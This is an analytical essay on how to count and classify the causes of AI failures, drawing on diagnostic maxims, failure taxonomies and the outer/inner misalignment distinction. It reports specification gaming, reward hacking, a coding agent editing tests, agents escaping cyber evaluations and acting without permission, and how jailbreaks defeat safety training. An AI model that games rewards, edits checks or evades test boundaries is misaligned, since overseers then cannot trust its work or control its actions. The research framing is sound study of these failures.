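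Case reports show how a single diagnosis can mislead. In *Occam's Razor Versus Hickam's Dictum*, a team attributed a patient's urinary symptoms to a rare skin disease, although the patient also had a urinary infection. *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient who seemed to have Boerhaave syndrome, a tear in the gullet, but actually had a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the gut. Blaser, Schaye and colleagues, in *Hickam’s dictum, Occam’s razor, and Crabtree’s bludgeon*, discuss a third maxim, Crabtree's bludgeon, about the tendency to make data fit an explanation one already likes.

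Treatment can show that a reduction has wrongly grouped failures with different causes. *Subacute Combined Degeneration Masking Spinal Stenosis* describes a man whose doctors had linked his symptoms to vitamin B12 deficiency. When similar symptoms appeared later, they considered the deficiency again, but a narrowing of the spine in his neck had got worse. The report advises doctors to question a diagnosis when the patient doesn't improve with treatment as expected. Similarly, if developers correct a reward and only half the failures attributed to it disappear, the category probably contains at least two causes.

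These are individual cases, so they don't show how often the search for one diagnosis fails. Aberegg, Poole and Locke (2024), in *Hickam's Dictum*, made the first formal analysis of multiple diagnoses. According to MDedge's *As Populations Age, Occam's Razor Loses Its Diagnostic Edge*, they analysed 220 published case records from 2017 to 2023 and found that the final diagnosis was a unifying one in every case. They also surveyed 265 physicians about four kinds of multiple diagnosis: a symptomless condition found by accident, a condition already in the patient's history, a disease causally related to the main one, and an independent disease with its own symptoms. Of these physicians, 79% judged the independent disease to be the least likely kind.

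This favours Occam, but less than it seems to, because the records came from a famous teaching hospital and a leading journal, and editors may prefer puzzles with a neat solution. MDedge also cites evidence that older patients with a known chronic illness were 30% to 60% less likely to receive treatment for an unrelated second condition than similar patients without the illness. This indirect evidence suggests that doctors who have already made one diagnosis sometimes miss another.

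The two maxims conflict less once we recognize that a unifying diagnosis can include several causally linked diseases. In the study's review of published articles, 40% of multiple diagnoses were causally linked, as when one disease is a complication of another. OpenAI's account of the goblins is a similar explanation, with two causally linked steps.

### What holds a category together

Medicine also has to decide when two cases are cases of the same disease. Many philosophers would say they are if the disease is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world and not just in how we sort things. In the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Members of such a kind share many properties, though no fixed list is common to all of them, and an underlying mechanism keeps the properties together. Boyd also allowed the properties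 to sustain one another directly, but later writers have mostly focused on mechanisms.

*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) applies the idea to medicine. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, and the damage disrupts signals. This mechanism explains why patients can lose vision, why lesions appear on brain scans, why many patients improve on drugs that suppress the immune system, and why disability tends to increase. A doctor who recognises the disease from some of these properties can therefore expect others. By contrast, cases of "fever of unknown origin" share only a symptom, so a doctor can't choose a treatment from the label.

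"Wrong answer" is the same sort of label. It covers missing knowledge, bad guesses and deliberate falsehoods, and knowing that an answer was wrong doesn't help a developer prevent another. A causal category should work more like a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, so that a developer can infer the mechanism from a few symptoms and the remedy from the mechanism.

De Canson also discusses how smoking can cause lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another. Because the mechanisms differ (uncontrolled cell division in one, reduced blood flow to the heart in the other), they count as two diseases with one historical cause. Stopping people from smoking would prevent cases of both, but the diseases need different treatments. A flawed reward could likewise produce two mechanisms in a model. Correcting the reward before training would then prevent both failures, but repairing the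 trained model might require fixing each separately.

Several philosophers reject the emphasis on mechanisms. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for the way we classify things, and that what matters is the stability of the cluster. Chemical elements are a common example, since the number of protons defines an element and isn't a mechanism. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that some natural kinds consist in property clusters, but that these clusters don't define natural kinds in general. A theory of model failure can leave this dispute open. A stable cluster with no known mechanism is a good place to look for a cause, but it becomes a causal category only when somebody finds a cause they can change.

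A harder objection is Craver's argument, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind. For instance, whether "desperation" and "task badness" count as one mechanism or two may depend on how much detail researchers include. So there may be no single correct number of categories, but people with a definite purpose, such as choosing between remedies, can still find out which number serves it best.

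### Is simplicity only a convenience?

A sceptic might say that we prefer fewer causes only because they are easier to handle. In *When is the simpler theory better?*, the philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that simpler theories are easier to remember, manipulate and test. He says the hard problem is why simplicity should have any bearing on what the world is like.

To judge a reduction, we first need to know what to count. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, uses the example of psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own benefit. Egoism needs one kind of ultimate desire, while a theory that also allows for altruism needs two. But egoism needs more beliefs, because it has to assume that people who help others believe they will benefit from it. A one-cause theory of model failure may similarly have fewer causes but more assumptions, if it needs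 a separate assumption to get from that cause to each symptom.

Vocabulary can also hide complexity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Sober's version applies to things that are green before 2050 or blue afterwards. "All emeralds are grue" is a short sentence, but it describes emeralds that change colour. A theorist could similarly invent one word for "flattery in conversation or hard-coding in programs" and claim to have found one category.

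Sober then works through a case in which having fewer causes does count as evidence. Two students, Al and Beth, are looking out at a lake during a seminar, and both come to believe that there is a sailboat with a red sail on it. Either they looked at the same object or they looked at different ones. Let c be the probability that an object on the lake is a red-sailed boat. Let a and b be the probabilities that Al and Beth form the belief when looking at such a boat, and m and n the probabilities that they form it when looking at something else. Then:

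P(both believe | same object) = cab + (1 − c)mn

P(both believe | different objects) = [ca + (1 − c)m][cb + (1 − c)n]

The first probability minus the second is c(1 − c)(a − m)(b − n). This difference is positive if c is neither 0 nor 1 and a red-sailed boat makes both students more likely to hold the belief. Their agreement is then evidence that they saw the same thing.

Suppose c is 0.1, a and b are 0.9, and m and n are 0.01. The shared belief then has a probability of about 0.081 if they looked at the same object and 0.0098 if they looked at different ones, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is roughly eight. We also need to know how probable it was beforehand that they would look at the same object. If each picks at random from r objects, that probability is 1/r, and the single object is the more probable explanation only if the ratio exceeds r − 1. With these numbers,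 that is true only when there are nine or fewer objects on the lake.

The same reasoning applies when flattery and hard-coding appear in the same model. If one fault in training would make both more likely, finding them together supports a shared fault. But if training has hundreds of places where a fault could arise, two separate faults may still be more probable. Choosing between these explanations requires facts about training, not just a count of the faults each one assumes.

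That makes the sceptic partly right. Sober thinks simplicity may have different justifications in different problems, and none at all in some. *Model Selection* goes further and argues that no principle of parsimony is universal and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. In the lake example, those facts concern eyesight and the number of boats. A researcher who prefers a single cause of model failure because it is simpler should therefore be able to name the facts about models that make a single cause more plausible.

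### Putting a price on extra categories

Simplicity can also matter because it helps with prediction. A theory with many adjustable numbers can fit the accidents of old data and then do badly on new data, which statisticians call overfitting. The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, charges a theory for every number it has to fit:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability of the observed data under the theory with its best-fitting parameters. A lower score is better.

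Suppose a developer has 300 failures and three remedies: correcting a reward, changing the training examples and rewriting the system prompt. Each remedy repairs a different 100 of the failures. The rival theories sort the failures into one, three or nine categories and predict, for each category, the probability that each remedy will work. The three probabilities within a category must add up to 1, so each category needs two parameters.

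With one category, each remedy works a third of the time, and −2 ln L is −2 × 300 ln(1/3), or 659.2. With three categories, the predicted remedy works 80% of the time and the others 10% each, so −2 ln L falls to −2 × (240 ln 0.8 + 60 ln 0.1), or 383.4. The nine-category theory splits each of those three categories by subject, say into medicine, law and coding, but the remedies work at the same rates as before.

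| Categories | k | −2 ln L | k ln n | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 659.2 | 11.4 | 670.6 |
| Three | 6 | 383.4 | 34.2 | 417.6 |
| Nine | 18 | 383.4 | 102.7 | 486.1 |

Three categories are clearly better than one or nine. A single category is the simplest option but discards information that would help the developer, while nine categories add 12 parameters and predict no better than three. For nine to be the best choice, the remedy they predict would have to work slightly more than 85% of the time, with the remaining cases split evenly between the other two remedies.

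The Akaike information criterion replaces k ln n with 2k, so with 300 failures the penalty for each parameter is 2 points instead of 5.7. Three categories still score best here. But if the nine-category theory were right 83% of the time, it would have the better Akaike score, while the three-category theory would still have the better Bayesian score. Sober points out that the two scores estimate different things. The Akaike score estimates how well the best-fitting version of a theory will predict new data, and the Bayesian score estimates how well the theory's different versions fit the existing data on average. Both scores also assume that the 300 failures are independent. If they were 300 copies of the same few mistakes, the scores would greatly overstate the evidence.

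Which theory scores best also depends on what the developer wants to predict. Suppose the developer wants to predict which of nine automatic checks will catch a failure, and exactly one check catches each failure. Each of the nine categories has its own check, which catches 80% of its failures, while the other eight catch 2.5% each. Every category now needs eight parameters, so the nine-category theory has 72. It still has the lowest, and therefore best, score at about 960, against 1,112 for three categories and 1,364 for one. A team choosing remedies should therefore sort the same 300 failures into three categories, while a team choosing checks should use nine.

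These scores are meaningful only if the judges label the failures before anyone knows which remedy worked. Suppose a reviewer looks at the results first, calls every failure that responded to a corrected reward a "reward failure", and does the same for the other two remedies. Each category then predicts its remedy perfectly, −2 ln L is zero, and the theory scores 34.2, far better than any theory whose labels were fixed beforehand. It would get the same score if the remedies had worked at random. To prevent this, the judges should label the failures from the transcripts alone, and the developer should try the remedies only after the labels are final.

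## What do the existing taxonomies sort failures by?

The scores in the 300-failure example depended on labels that someone had already assigned. Researchers choose such labels in very different ways. Some sort failures by the visible symptom, and others by the part of the system that failed, where the fault came from, whether anybody intended it, or what people did about it afterwards. Any of these can be a sensible choice, because a taxonomy, unlike a reduction, doesn't have to name causes, but this also means that a list of 14 classes isn't evidence for 14 causes.

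### Origins and consequences

In 1994, the computer scientist Peter Neumann published a list of ten sources of computer risk. Most are points where a fault can enter a system, such as its requirements, design, hardware, programming or maintenance, but the list also includes wilful misuse and acts of God. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, start from this list, but for AI they leave out hardware and want finer distinctions for software.

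Their replacement has four scales, which they adapted from earlier work by Yampolskiy. One sorts consequences into nine combinations, such as physical harm to an individual or financial harm to a company. Another records whether the failure was accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. The other two cover preventability, which has four grades, and the stage of the product's life when the failure was introduced, which has six options from concept to decommissioning. In one of their cases, a partly self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian it had classified as a false alarm, after frequent reactions to actual false alarms had made the ride jerky. They code this as physical harm to an individual, negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced in testing.

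If each failure gets one value on each scale, there are 9 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 864 possible codes. A fifth scale with four values would quadruple that number even if no one had discovered a new kind of failure.

The values also depend on judgement. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure negligent if people did not foresee it but could have. They code Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages within hours of starting to learn from Twitter users, as accidental, but another coder might well think that Microsoft should have foreseen this. They accept that their codes for agency and preventability are partly subjective. Their scheme also covers harms as well as malfunctions. They count Chinese censorship software as a failure because of its social effects, even though they say it does exactly what its makers intended.

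Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, concentrate on technical causes. They designed their scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm. Annotators label what the system was for, what methods it used and why it failed. They add labels as needed instead of choosing from a fixed list, and mark each one "known" or "potential".

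In one of the incidents, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The goal, translation, is obvious from the news reports, which also mention that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks. To find the cause, the annotator looks up similar incidents, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy", and asks what experts know about such systems. The annotator then labels the cause as "distributional bias" and "limited training data".

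Nobody outside Facebook tested either explanation by changing the training data, and this is typical of the scheme. Annotators gave each of the first 41 incidents an average of 3.78 failure causes, and 51% of all labels were only "potential". Some labels don't name a cause of the failure. "Lack of transparency", for example, can describe what stops engineers from diagnosing a bias rather than what created it.

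Annotators also see the labels on earlier incidents before choosing their own, so one guess can influence the next. In the conference version of the paper, Pittaras and McGregor plan to show annotators each other's labels too, and they treat disagreement as a sign that a system is hard to diagnose. Sharing labels may help annotators find a plausible explanation, but researchers couldn't then use agreement between them as an independent check.

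### Who acted, and whether they meant to

The broadest current scheme is *The AI Risk Repository*, by a group based at MIT (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). By March 2025 it contained 1,612 risks collected from 65 documents. Some of these documents sorted risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do, so the group made two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. Each criterion also has an "other" option, which gives 27 combinations.

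Slattery and colleagues started from a 2016 classification by Yampolskiy, tried it on samples of the risks, and revised it over three rounds until the categories stopped changing. They then coded 41% of the risks as caused by AI and 39% as caused by humans. They coded 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and 62% as occurring after deployment and 13% before it.

These percentages describe the literature, not how often anything happens. The coders followed the wording of each document and avoided interpreting it, so a risk that many writers mention counts many times even if it has never occurred. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed some of them with the team, so there was no second set of labels to compare. (The paper does mention 91% agreement between two people, but that concerned which articles to include.)

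"Causal" also has a weaker meaning here than in an experiment. ChatGPT's goblins and an invented citation would both count as caused by AI, unintentional and post-deployment, yet removing the reward for a playful style would not stop a model from inventing citations. The group's other taxonomy, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, can also put failures with different causes together. Its subdomain for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals includes both reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a model that behaved as intended in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Dividing failures into wrong objectives and wrong generalisations would separate the two.

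### Symptoms and places in the system

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts published research on models' mistakes by kind of reasoning (informal, formal or about the physical world) and by type of failure. Fundamental failures come from the model's architecture and affect many tasks, application-specific failures belong to a particular domain, and robustness failures appear when a small change to the question makes the model answer wrongly. Combining the three kinds of reasoning with the three types of failure gives nine categories.

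The survey often puts one failure into two of its types. It classes cognitive biases, such as being swayed by the order of information, as fundamental failures that also show up as robustness problems. Trouble with tracking other people's beliefs is application-specific but also makes models less robust. The types overlap because "fundamental" is a claim about where a failure comes from, while "robustness" describes a pattern in the model's answers.

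Song and colleagues trace cognitive biases to three origins: the human writing in the training data, the architecture's processing of text in order, and training on the judgements of biased human raters. If they are right, one class of symptom has at least three causes, and cleaning up the data would address only one of them.

The best-documented list of symptoms is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It covers systems in which several language models with different roles work on a task together. Six experts read 150 records of such systems at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure they saw until they found no new ones. This took each expert over 20 hours.

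MAST sorts 14 failure modes into three categories. Five modes concern system design, such as repeating finished steps and not noticing that the task is complete. Six concern misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring what another agent said. The other three concern checking the result. The researchers later applied the list to 1,642 records, mostly from GPT-4 and Claude models. Repeated steps were the most common mode at 15.7%, though newer models may fail in different proportions.

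MAST's three categories suggest where to make repairs, but its modes are mostly symptoms. Cemri and colleagues give three possible reasons why an agent disobeys its task instructions: a badly designed system, a vague request from the user, or a limitation of the model. Even the symptoms can be hard to separate. In one example, an agent managing a phone service didn't tell its supervisor what format a username should have, and the supervisor didn't ask, so the login kept failing. The researchers label this withholding information, but MAST also has a mode for failing to ask for clarification, which fits the supervisor's behavior.

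*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) explicitly sorts failures by where they occur, using four levels. The first level covers technical components such as the model and its data. The second is the loop in which an agent plans, acts and checks. The third is whether the agent does only what it is allowed to do. The fourth is the network of agents and the people who oversee it.

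They put this year's cyber evaluations, in which agents reached real systems outside the test, at all four levels. An agent found a way out, carried on past the point where it should have stopped, affected systems without permission, and exposed weak oversight of the test. The first three levels here describe successive steps in one chain of events, and blocking the way out could have prevented everything after it, so the four levels don't show that there were four separate causes.

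### How far annotators agree

Cemri and colleagues are unusual in having measured whether different people apply their labels in the same way. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the proportion of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

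The correction matters most for rare failures. Suppose two annotators each mark a failure mode in 15% of the records. By chance, both would mark it in 0.15 × 0.15 of the records and neither would in 0.85 × 0.85, so p_e is 0.745. If they agree on 94% of the records, kappa is (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76. If one of them marked no failures at all, they would still agree on 85% of the records, but kappa would be 0.

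These numbers are close to a real result. Cemri and colleagues used o1, an OpenAI model, to label all their records, and compared some of its labels with those of human experts. With the definitions alone, o1 agreed with the experts 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.58. After the researchers added worked examples, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.77, though o1 still missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked.

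The best-known figure for MAST is a kappa of 0.88 between human experts. Three experts labelled five records at a time, discussed every disagreement, and then rewrote, merged or removed failure modes before the next round. They did this three times, and 0.88 is their average from the final rounds. It shows that people who have discussed the definitions together can apply them consistently, but it is weaker evidence of how consistently a newcomer would apply them. The experts also labelled records from two systems that had not been used to create the list, this time without changing the definitions. Their kappa was 0.79, which is probably the better guide to how MAST performs on new material.

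Such agreement isn't guaranteed. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of what groups of models lose by having to coordinate, four experts judged whether agents had properly established the facts they shared. Their agreement was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, models acting as judges disagreed about the finer causes of failure even when given identical inputs and definitions. Both studies used their own labels, so their results don't show that MAST is unreliable, but they do suggest that a clear written definition isn't enough to produce agreement.

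### What people did afterwards

The largest recent collection sorts responses to failures rather than the failures themselves. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) searched 9,705 news articles from three incident databases, using the language model GPT-5-mini to extract what people had done about each problem. About 6,900 articles mentioned some action. For example, the model extracted an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and several other measures from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids.

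GPT-5-mini then drafted categories from batches of the actions, and the researchers compared its drafts with an existing MIT list of 23 kinds of remedy. They added nine, making 32 kinds in eight categories. One of the new categories, "Avoidance & Denial", covers organisations that reject responsibility or deny that any harm occurred.

Popchanovska and colleagues describe the additions as a 67% expansion, but that figure is the ratio of new labels to old ones. GPT-5-mini assigned 9,629 labels for the new kinds of remedy and 14,365 for the old ones. The number of kinds grew by 39%, from 23 to 32. The researchers reviewed 300 of the classified texts by hand and counted a label as accurate when they agreed on it among themselves, which isn't the same as comparing annotators who worked separately. Different prompts changed the share of each category by only 1 to 3%, but the model could have made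 the same mistakes with every prompt.

Despite the title, counting responses can't show which ones work, because a shutdown that solved a problem and an apology that changed nothing each add one label. Since each article is labeled separately, an incident with a lot of press coverage could also count many times.

### One chatbot under three schemes

Air Canada's chatbot once gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death. The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, cost the airline US$482 in refunds plus legal costs, and according to Popchanovska and colleagues, it then suspended the chatbot. Applying the definitions of three schemes gives these labels:

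| Scheme | What the coder decides | Labels for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Who suffered, how far people intended it, how preventable it was, and when the fault entered | Financial harm to an individual and a company; accidental or negligent; preventable with some difficulty; development or testing |
| Slattery and colleagues (causal taxonomy) | What caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and when it occurs | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
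| Popchanovska and colleagues | What people did in response | Financial and compensation remedies; system and feature restrictions |

The first two schemes give different times for the same incident. Scott and Yampolskiy ask when the fault entered the product, which was probably before the airline released the chatbot, while Slattery and colleagues ask when the risk occurs, which was after the release.

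The taxonomies also differ on who acted. In the causal taxonomy, the chatbot itself can be the cause. But a coder who read the case as the airline's decision to deploy an unreliable chatbot would choose "human", and one who thought both applied would have to choose "other". Scott and Yampolskiy's scale rates only people. They coded a similar case, in which PayPal's assistant answered "Great!" to a user who had just been scammed, as accidental. But under their definition, Air Canada was negligent if it could have foreseen that its chatbot would make things up.

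The remedies provide little evidence about the cause. A refund compensates the customer without changing the chatbot, and a suspension stops all the chatbot's errors, whatever their cause, so it isn't surgical in Woodward's sense. Pan and colleagues classify the incident as a failure of a technical component and list source verification among the controls for that level. If the airline had made the chatbot check its answers against the published fare rules, and the errors had stopped, that would have been much better evidence about what went wrong.

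### Why the lists keep growing

New kinds of system bring new failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists the failures of agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some have no counterpart in MAST, such as a useful capability that the other agents never discover. Conversely, three MAST modes don't apply to these agents, because losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps all presuppose a shared process, which these agents don't have. So when Cemri and colleagues stopped finding new modes, they had exhausted only the failures of the systems they were studying, and they don't claim that MAST is complete.

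Lists also grow when people use AI for more things or worry about more of its effects. The MIT group (Slattery and colleagues) based its second taxonomy on an earlier one for language models. The earlier taxonomy had six areas of risk, none of which suited failures of system safety, attacks on AI systems or competition between developers, so the group added to it. By March 2026, the group had collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, 113 more risks than a year earlier. Many of these are new descriptions of old concerns, because the group records risks as other writers present them.

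Finally, closer study splits one symptom into several. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimated probabilities together, and on one question their estimates drifted towards the middle so that they could agree. This didn't fit any single MAST mode. The paper calls it closest to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, but in the original list, mode 2.4 is withholding information. A longer list can describe more cases, but it also makes the labels easier to confuse.

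This growth is consistent with a theory that has few causes, because one faulty reward could produce a dozen symptoms that researchers might discover one at a time.

### What a long list is good for

Engineers made lists of failures long before language models existed. In failure mode and effects analysis, they write down how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure, how they would notice it and what would limit the damage. In a second procedure, they collect reports of failures from the field and track whether each one has been fixed. Pan and colleagues adapt both to AI. These methods need labels that people can apply quickly to a new report, even if nobody knows the cause yet.

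Lists help with reporting because they show what people have left out. On average, the documents in the MIT repository cover only 8 of its 24 subdomains, and none covers them all. But reports of failures can't give a failure rate by themselves. Ten reports of invented citations could come from a hundred uses or from a million, so Pan and colleagues use incident stories to identify kinds of failure and don't calculate rates from them.

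A list of failure types gives people who test systems or choose between them information that a single score leaves out. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that a model with 75% accuracy might fail randomly or systematically in the other 25% of cases, and that its failures might be harmless or catastrophic. Cemri and colleagues compared MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems that imitate software companies, using the same model in both. MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures of system design and coordination, but 1.56 times as many failures of checking.

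Developers can use the same labels to measure how a change in training affects failures. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied all 14 MAST modes, with their original definitions, to conversations between small models before and after such a change. The share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with a failure of checking or stopping fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. A language model assigned the labels, so some may be wrong, but the comparison still shows that most of the problem remains.

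Knowing the precise symptom can also be enough to make a repair. In ChatDev, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the agent playing the chief executive had agreed. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and task success rose by 9.4%. In another experiment, they added a check that the finished program did what the user had asked for, which raised success by 15.6%. Many tasks still failed, but neither improvement required knowing why the model had overstepped its role or missed its mistakes.

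## Is every failure either a wrong objective or a wrong generalisation?

A reduction has to identify where the fault lies, although a developer can sometimes repair a symptom without knowing its cause. The best-known reduction in AI safety divides faults into outer misalignment, where the training objective differs from what the developer wanted, and inner misalignment, where the model learns something other than the training objective.

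### Two gaps between intention and behaviour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced this pair of terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They start from a training process that adjusts a network to score well on a base objective, such as a reward or a loss function. Sometimes the resulting network is itself an optimiser, searching through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Programmers choose only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whichever one training happened to produce that performed well.

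The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the programmers' intention and the base objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

Their toy example of an inner failure is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives fit its training equally well:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

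O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

The agent now enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors. It may go to the door, or it may reliably go to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, the programmers rewarded the right thing but still got an agent that pursues the wrong one.

In this original sense, only an optimiser can be inner misaligned. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and a language model may likewise flatter people without any such search. Researchers soon began applying both terms to models of any kind, and one of the 2019 paper's authors has agreed that the definitions became fuzzy as a result. Used broadly, the two terms are close to specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the objective as written but not as intended, and goal misgeneralisation.

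### The boat and the coin

One textbook case dates from 2016, when OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The programmers wanted it to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The agent went round in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets while its boat was on fire. This is specification gaming, because the agent did what the score rewarded.

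The usual example of goal misgeneralisation is CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct, but in the training levels going to the far right also meant reaching the coin, so the reward did not favour one goal over the other.

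These two failures need different fixes. Programmers could give the boat points for passing waypoints on the course. More training under the old scoring would only make it better at circling. For CoinRun, they could keep the reward the same and vary the coin's position during training. Since either change can be made without the other, dividing failures into these two causes meets one of the main standards for a good reduction, at least in simple games.

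The two causes are harder to separate in language models. The reward that led ChatGPT to mention goblins was a wrong objective. The spread of those mentions beyond the Nerdy personality looks like a wrong generalisation, but it may also be partly the result of a wrong objective. OpenAI traces the spread partly to fine-tuning, and a model that imitates its fine-tuning examples is doing what that stage of training rewards.

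### Two causes of jailbreaks

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a similar pair of causes to explain why safety training fails against jailbreaks. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can bring these objectives into conflict. The model then has to trade one off against another, and sometimes gives up safety.

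Their other cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining text is much more varied than the examples in safety training, so a model can follow many kinds of request that it has never learned to refuse.

The parallel with outer and inner misalignment isn't exact. The developer may have wanted each of the competing objectives, and the fault may lie in how training balances them. A model that doesn't recognise an unfamiliar kind of harmful request may have learned to refuse too narrow a range of requests, rather than acquired a different goal.

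Wei and colleagues tested the idea of competing objectives by altering the part of a prompt that was supposed to create the conflict. On GPT-4, one attack's success rate across 32 harmful requests fell from 22% to 6%, and another's fell from 25% to zero. They tested mismatched generalisation by comparing models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand requests in one unusual form, so it rarely gave harmful answers to them. GPT-4 could understand them and complied with some, so the more capable model was easier to attack in this case.

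They argue that making models larger removes neither cause. Competing objectives come from how developers set up training, which stays the same in a larger model. Mismatched generalisation may get worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability.

Narrow repairs did not solve the problem either. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3, an early model, to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded. Wei and colleagues call their evidence indirect because they could only send prompts to the companies' models and could not retrain a model with one cause removed.

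*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) still uses this account to explain why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness. By its definitions, mismatched generalisation affects areas that the safety data leaves out, and lack of robustness affects areas where the data contains too few harmful examples. Having no examples and having too few differ only in degree, and adding examples should help with both, so it isn't clear that lack of robustness is a new cause.

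Peláez-González and colleagues also need a class of "mixed attacks" that exploit more than one weakness. Similarly, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) associates one family of attacks mainly with each of the two original causes, but adds that both causes probably operate at once. There could still be two causes, since two causes can produce one failure together, but sorting attacks into two groups is a poor way to count the causes.

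Counting the mechanisms inside a model gives yet another total. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that the same change in a model's attention occurs in several kinds of jailbreak, which suggests a shared mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that many jailbreaks weaken a model's internal signal that a request is harmful. But the size of this effect did not clearly match how often an attack succeeded, so jailbreaks may also work in other ways. Even a single mechanism could have two causes in training.

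### Must every failure be one or the other?

On the broad definitions, every failure must involve at least one of the two gaps. If the objective matches the developer's intention and the model's behaviour matches the objective, then the behaviour matches the intention and there is no failure. This is true by logic alone, so no experiment could count against it, and it applies equally to a hard-coded test and a poisoned recipe. To learn anything from dividing failures this way, we have to specify what counts as the objective.

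The red doors show how much depends on that choice. Let r be the reward for reaching a door, and compare an agent that always finds a door with one that always finds something red:

E[r | seeks doors, training mazes] = E[r | seeks red, training mazes] = 1

E[r | seeks doors, new maze] = 1, but E[r | seeks red, new maze] = 0

If the objective is r alone, it is correct in every maze, and the agent that seeks red things is inner misaligned. But some researchers count the training mazes as part of the objective, because the score depends on them as well as on r. Under that definition, the agent has a perfect score on the objective, so nothing went wrong in the learning. The same behaviour is then an outer failure, because the objective included only mazes with red doors.

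Critics of the wider definition point out that training never matches the world exactly. Almost any failure that first appears after release would therefore count as outer misalignment, and the idea of inner misalignment would have little use.

Carelessly mixing definitions can leave a failure out of both categories. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for walking into lava, but there is no lava in training. Someone who judges the reward only by the behaviour it encourages in training will find it acceptable. If the agent has learned this reward exactly, it will walk into any lava it meets, but it will still count as inner aligned because it is following the reward. These definitions miss the failure because they cover the reward only in training but the agent everywhere.

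If a reward gives full marks for a cheat, a model that cheats has learned its objective correctly, and the fault is in the objective. Some critics say that reward hacking is both a wrong objective and a wrong generalisation, because it requires a reward that can be exploited and a model able to exploit it. The model's ability is a cause in the interventionist sense, since a less able model would not find the exploit, but it isn't a gap between the model and its objective.

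The critics have a better case when we see only the symptom. Suppose a released coding agent edits a test. If it could edit tests in training and got full marks for doing so, the reward was wrong. If instead the training tests were accurate and the agent couldn't change them, "write working code" and "make the tests pass" earned the same score, just as doors and red things did, and the agent learned the aim that the developer didn't want. The edited test looks the same either way, so a developer would have to examine the training tasks to decide whether to correct the scoring or add tasks where the two aims conflict.

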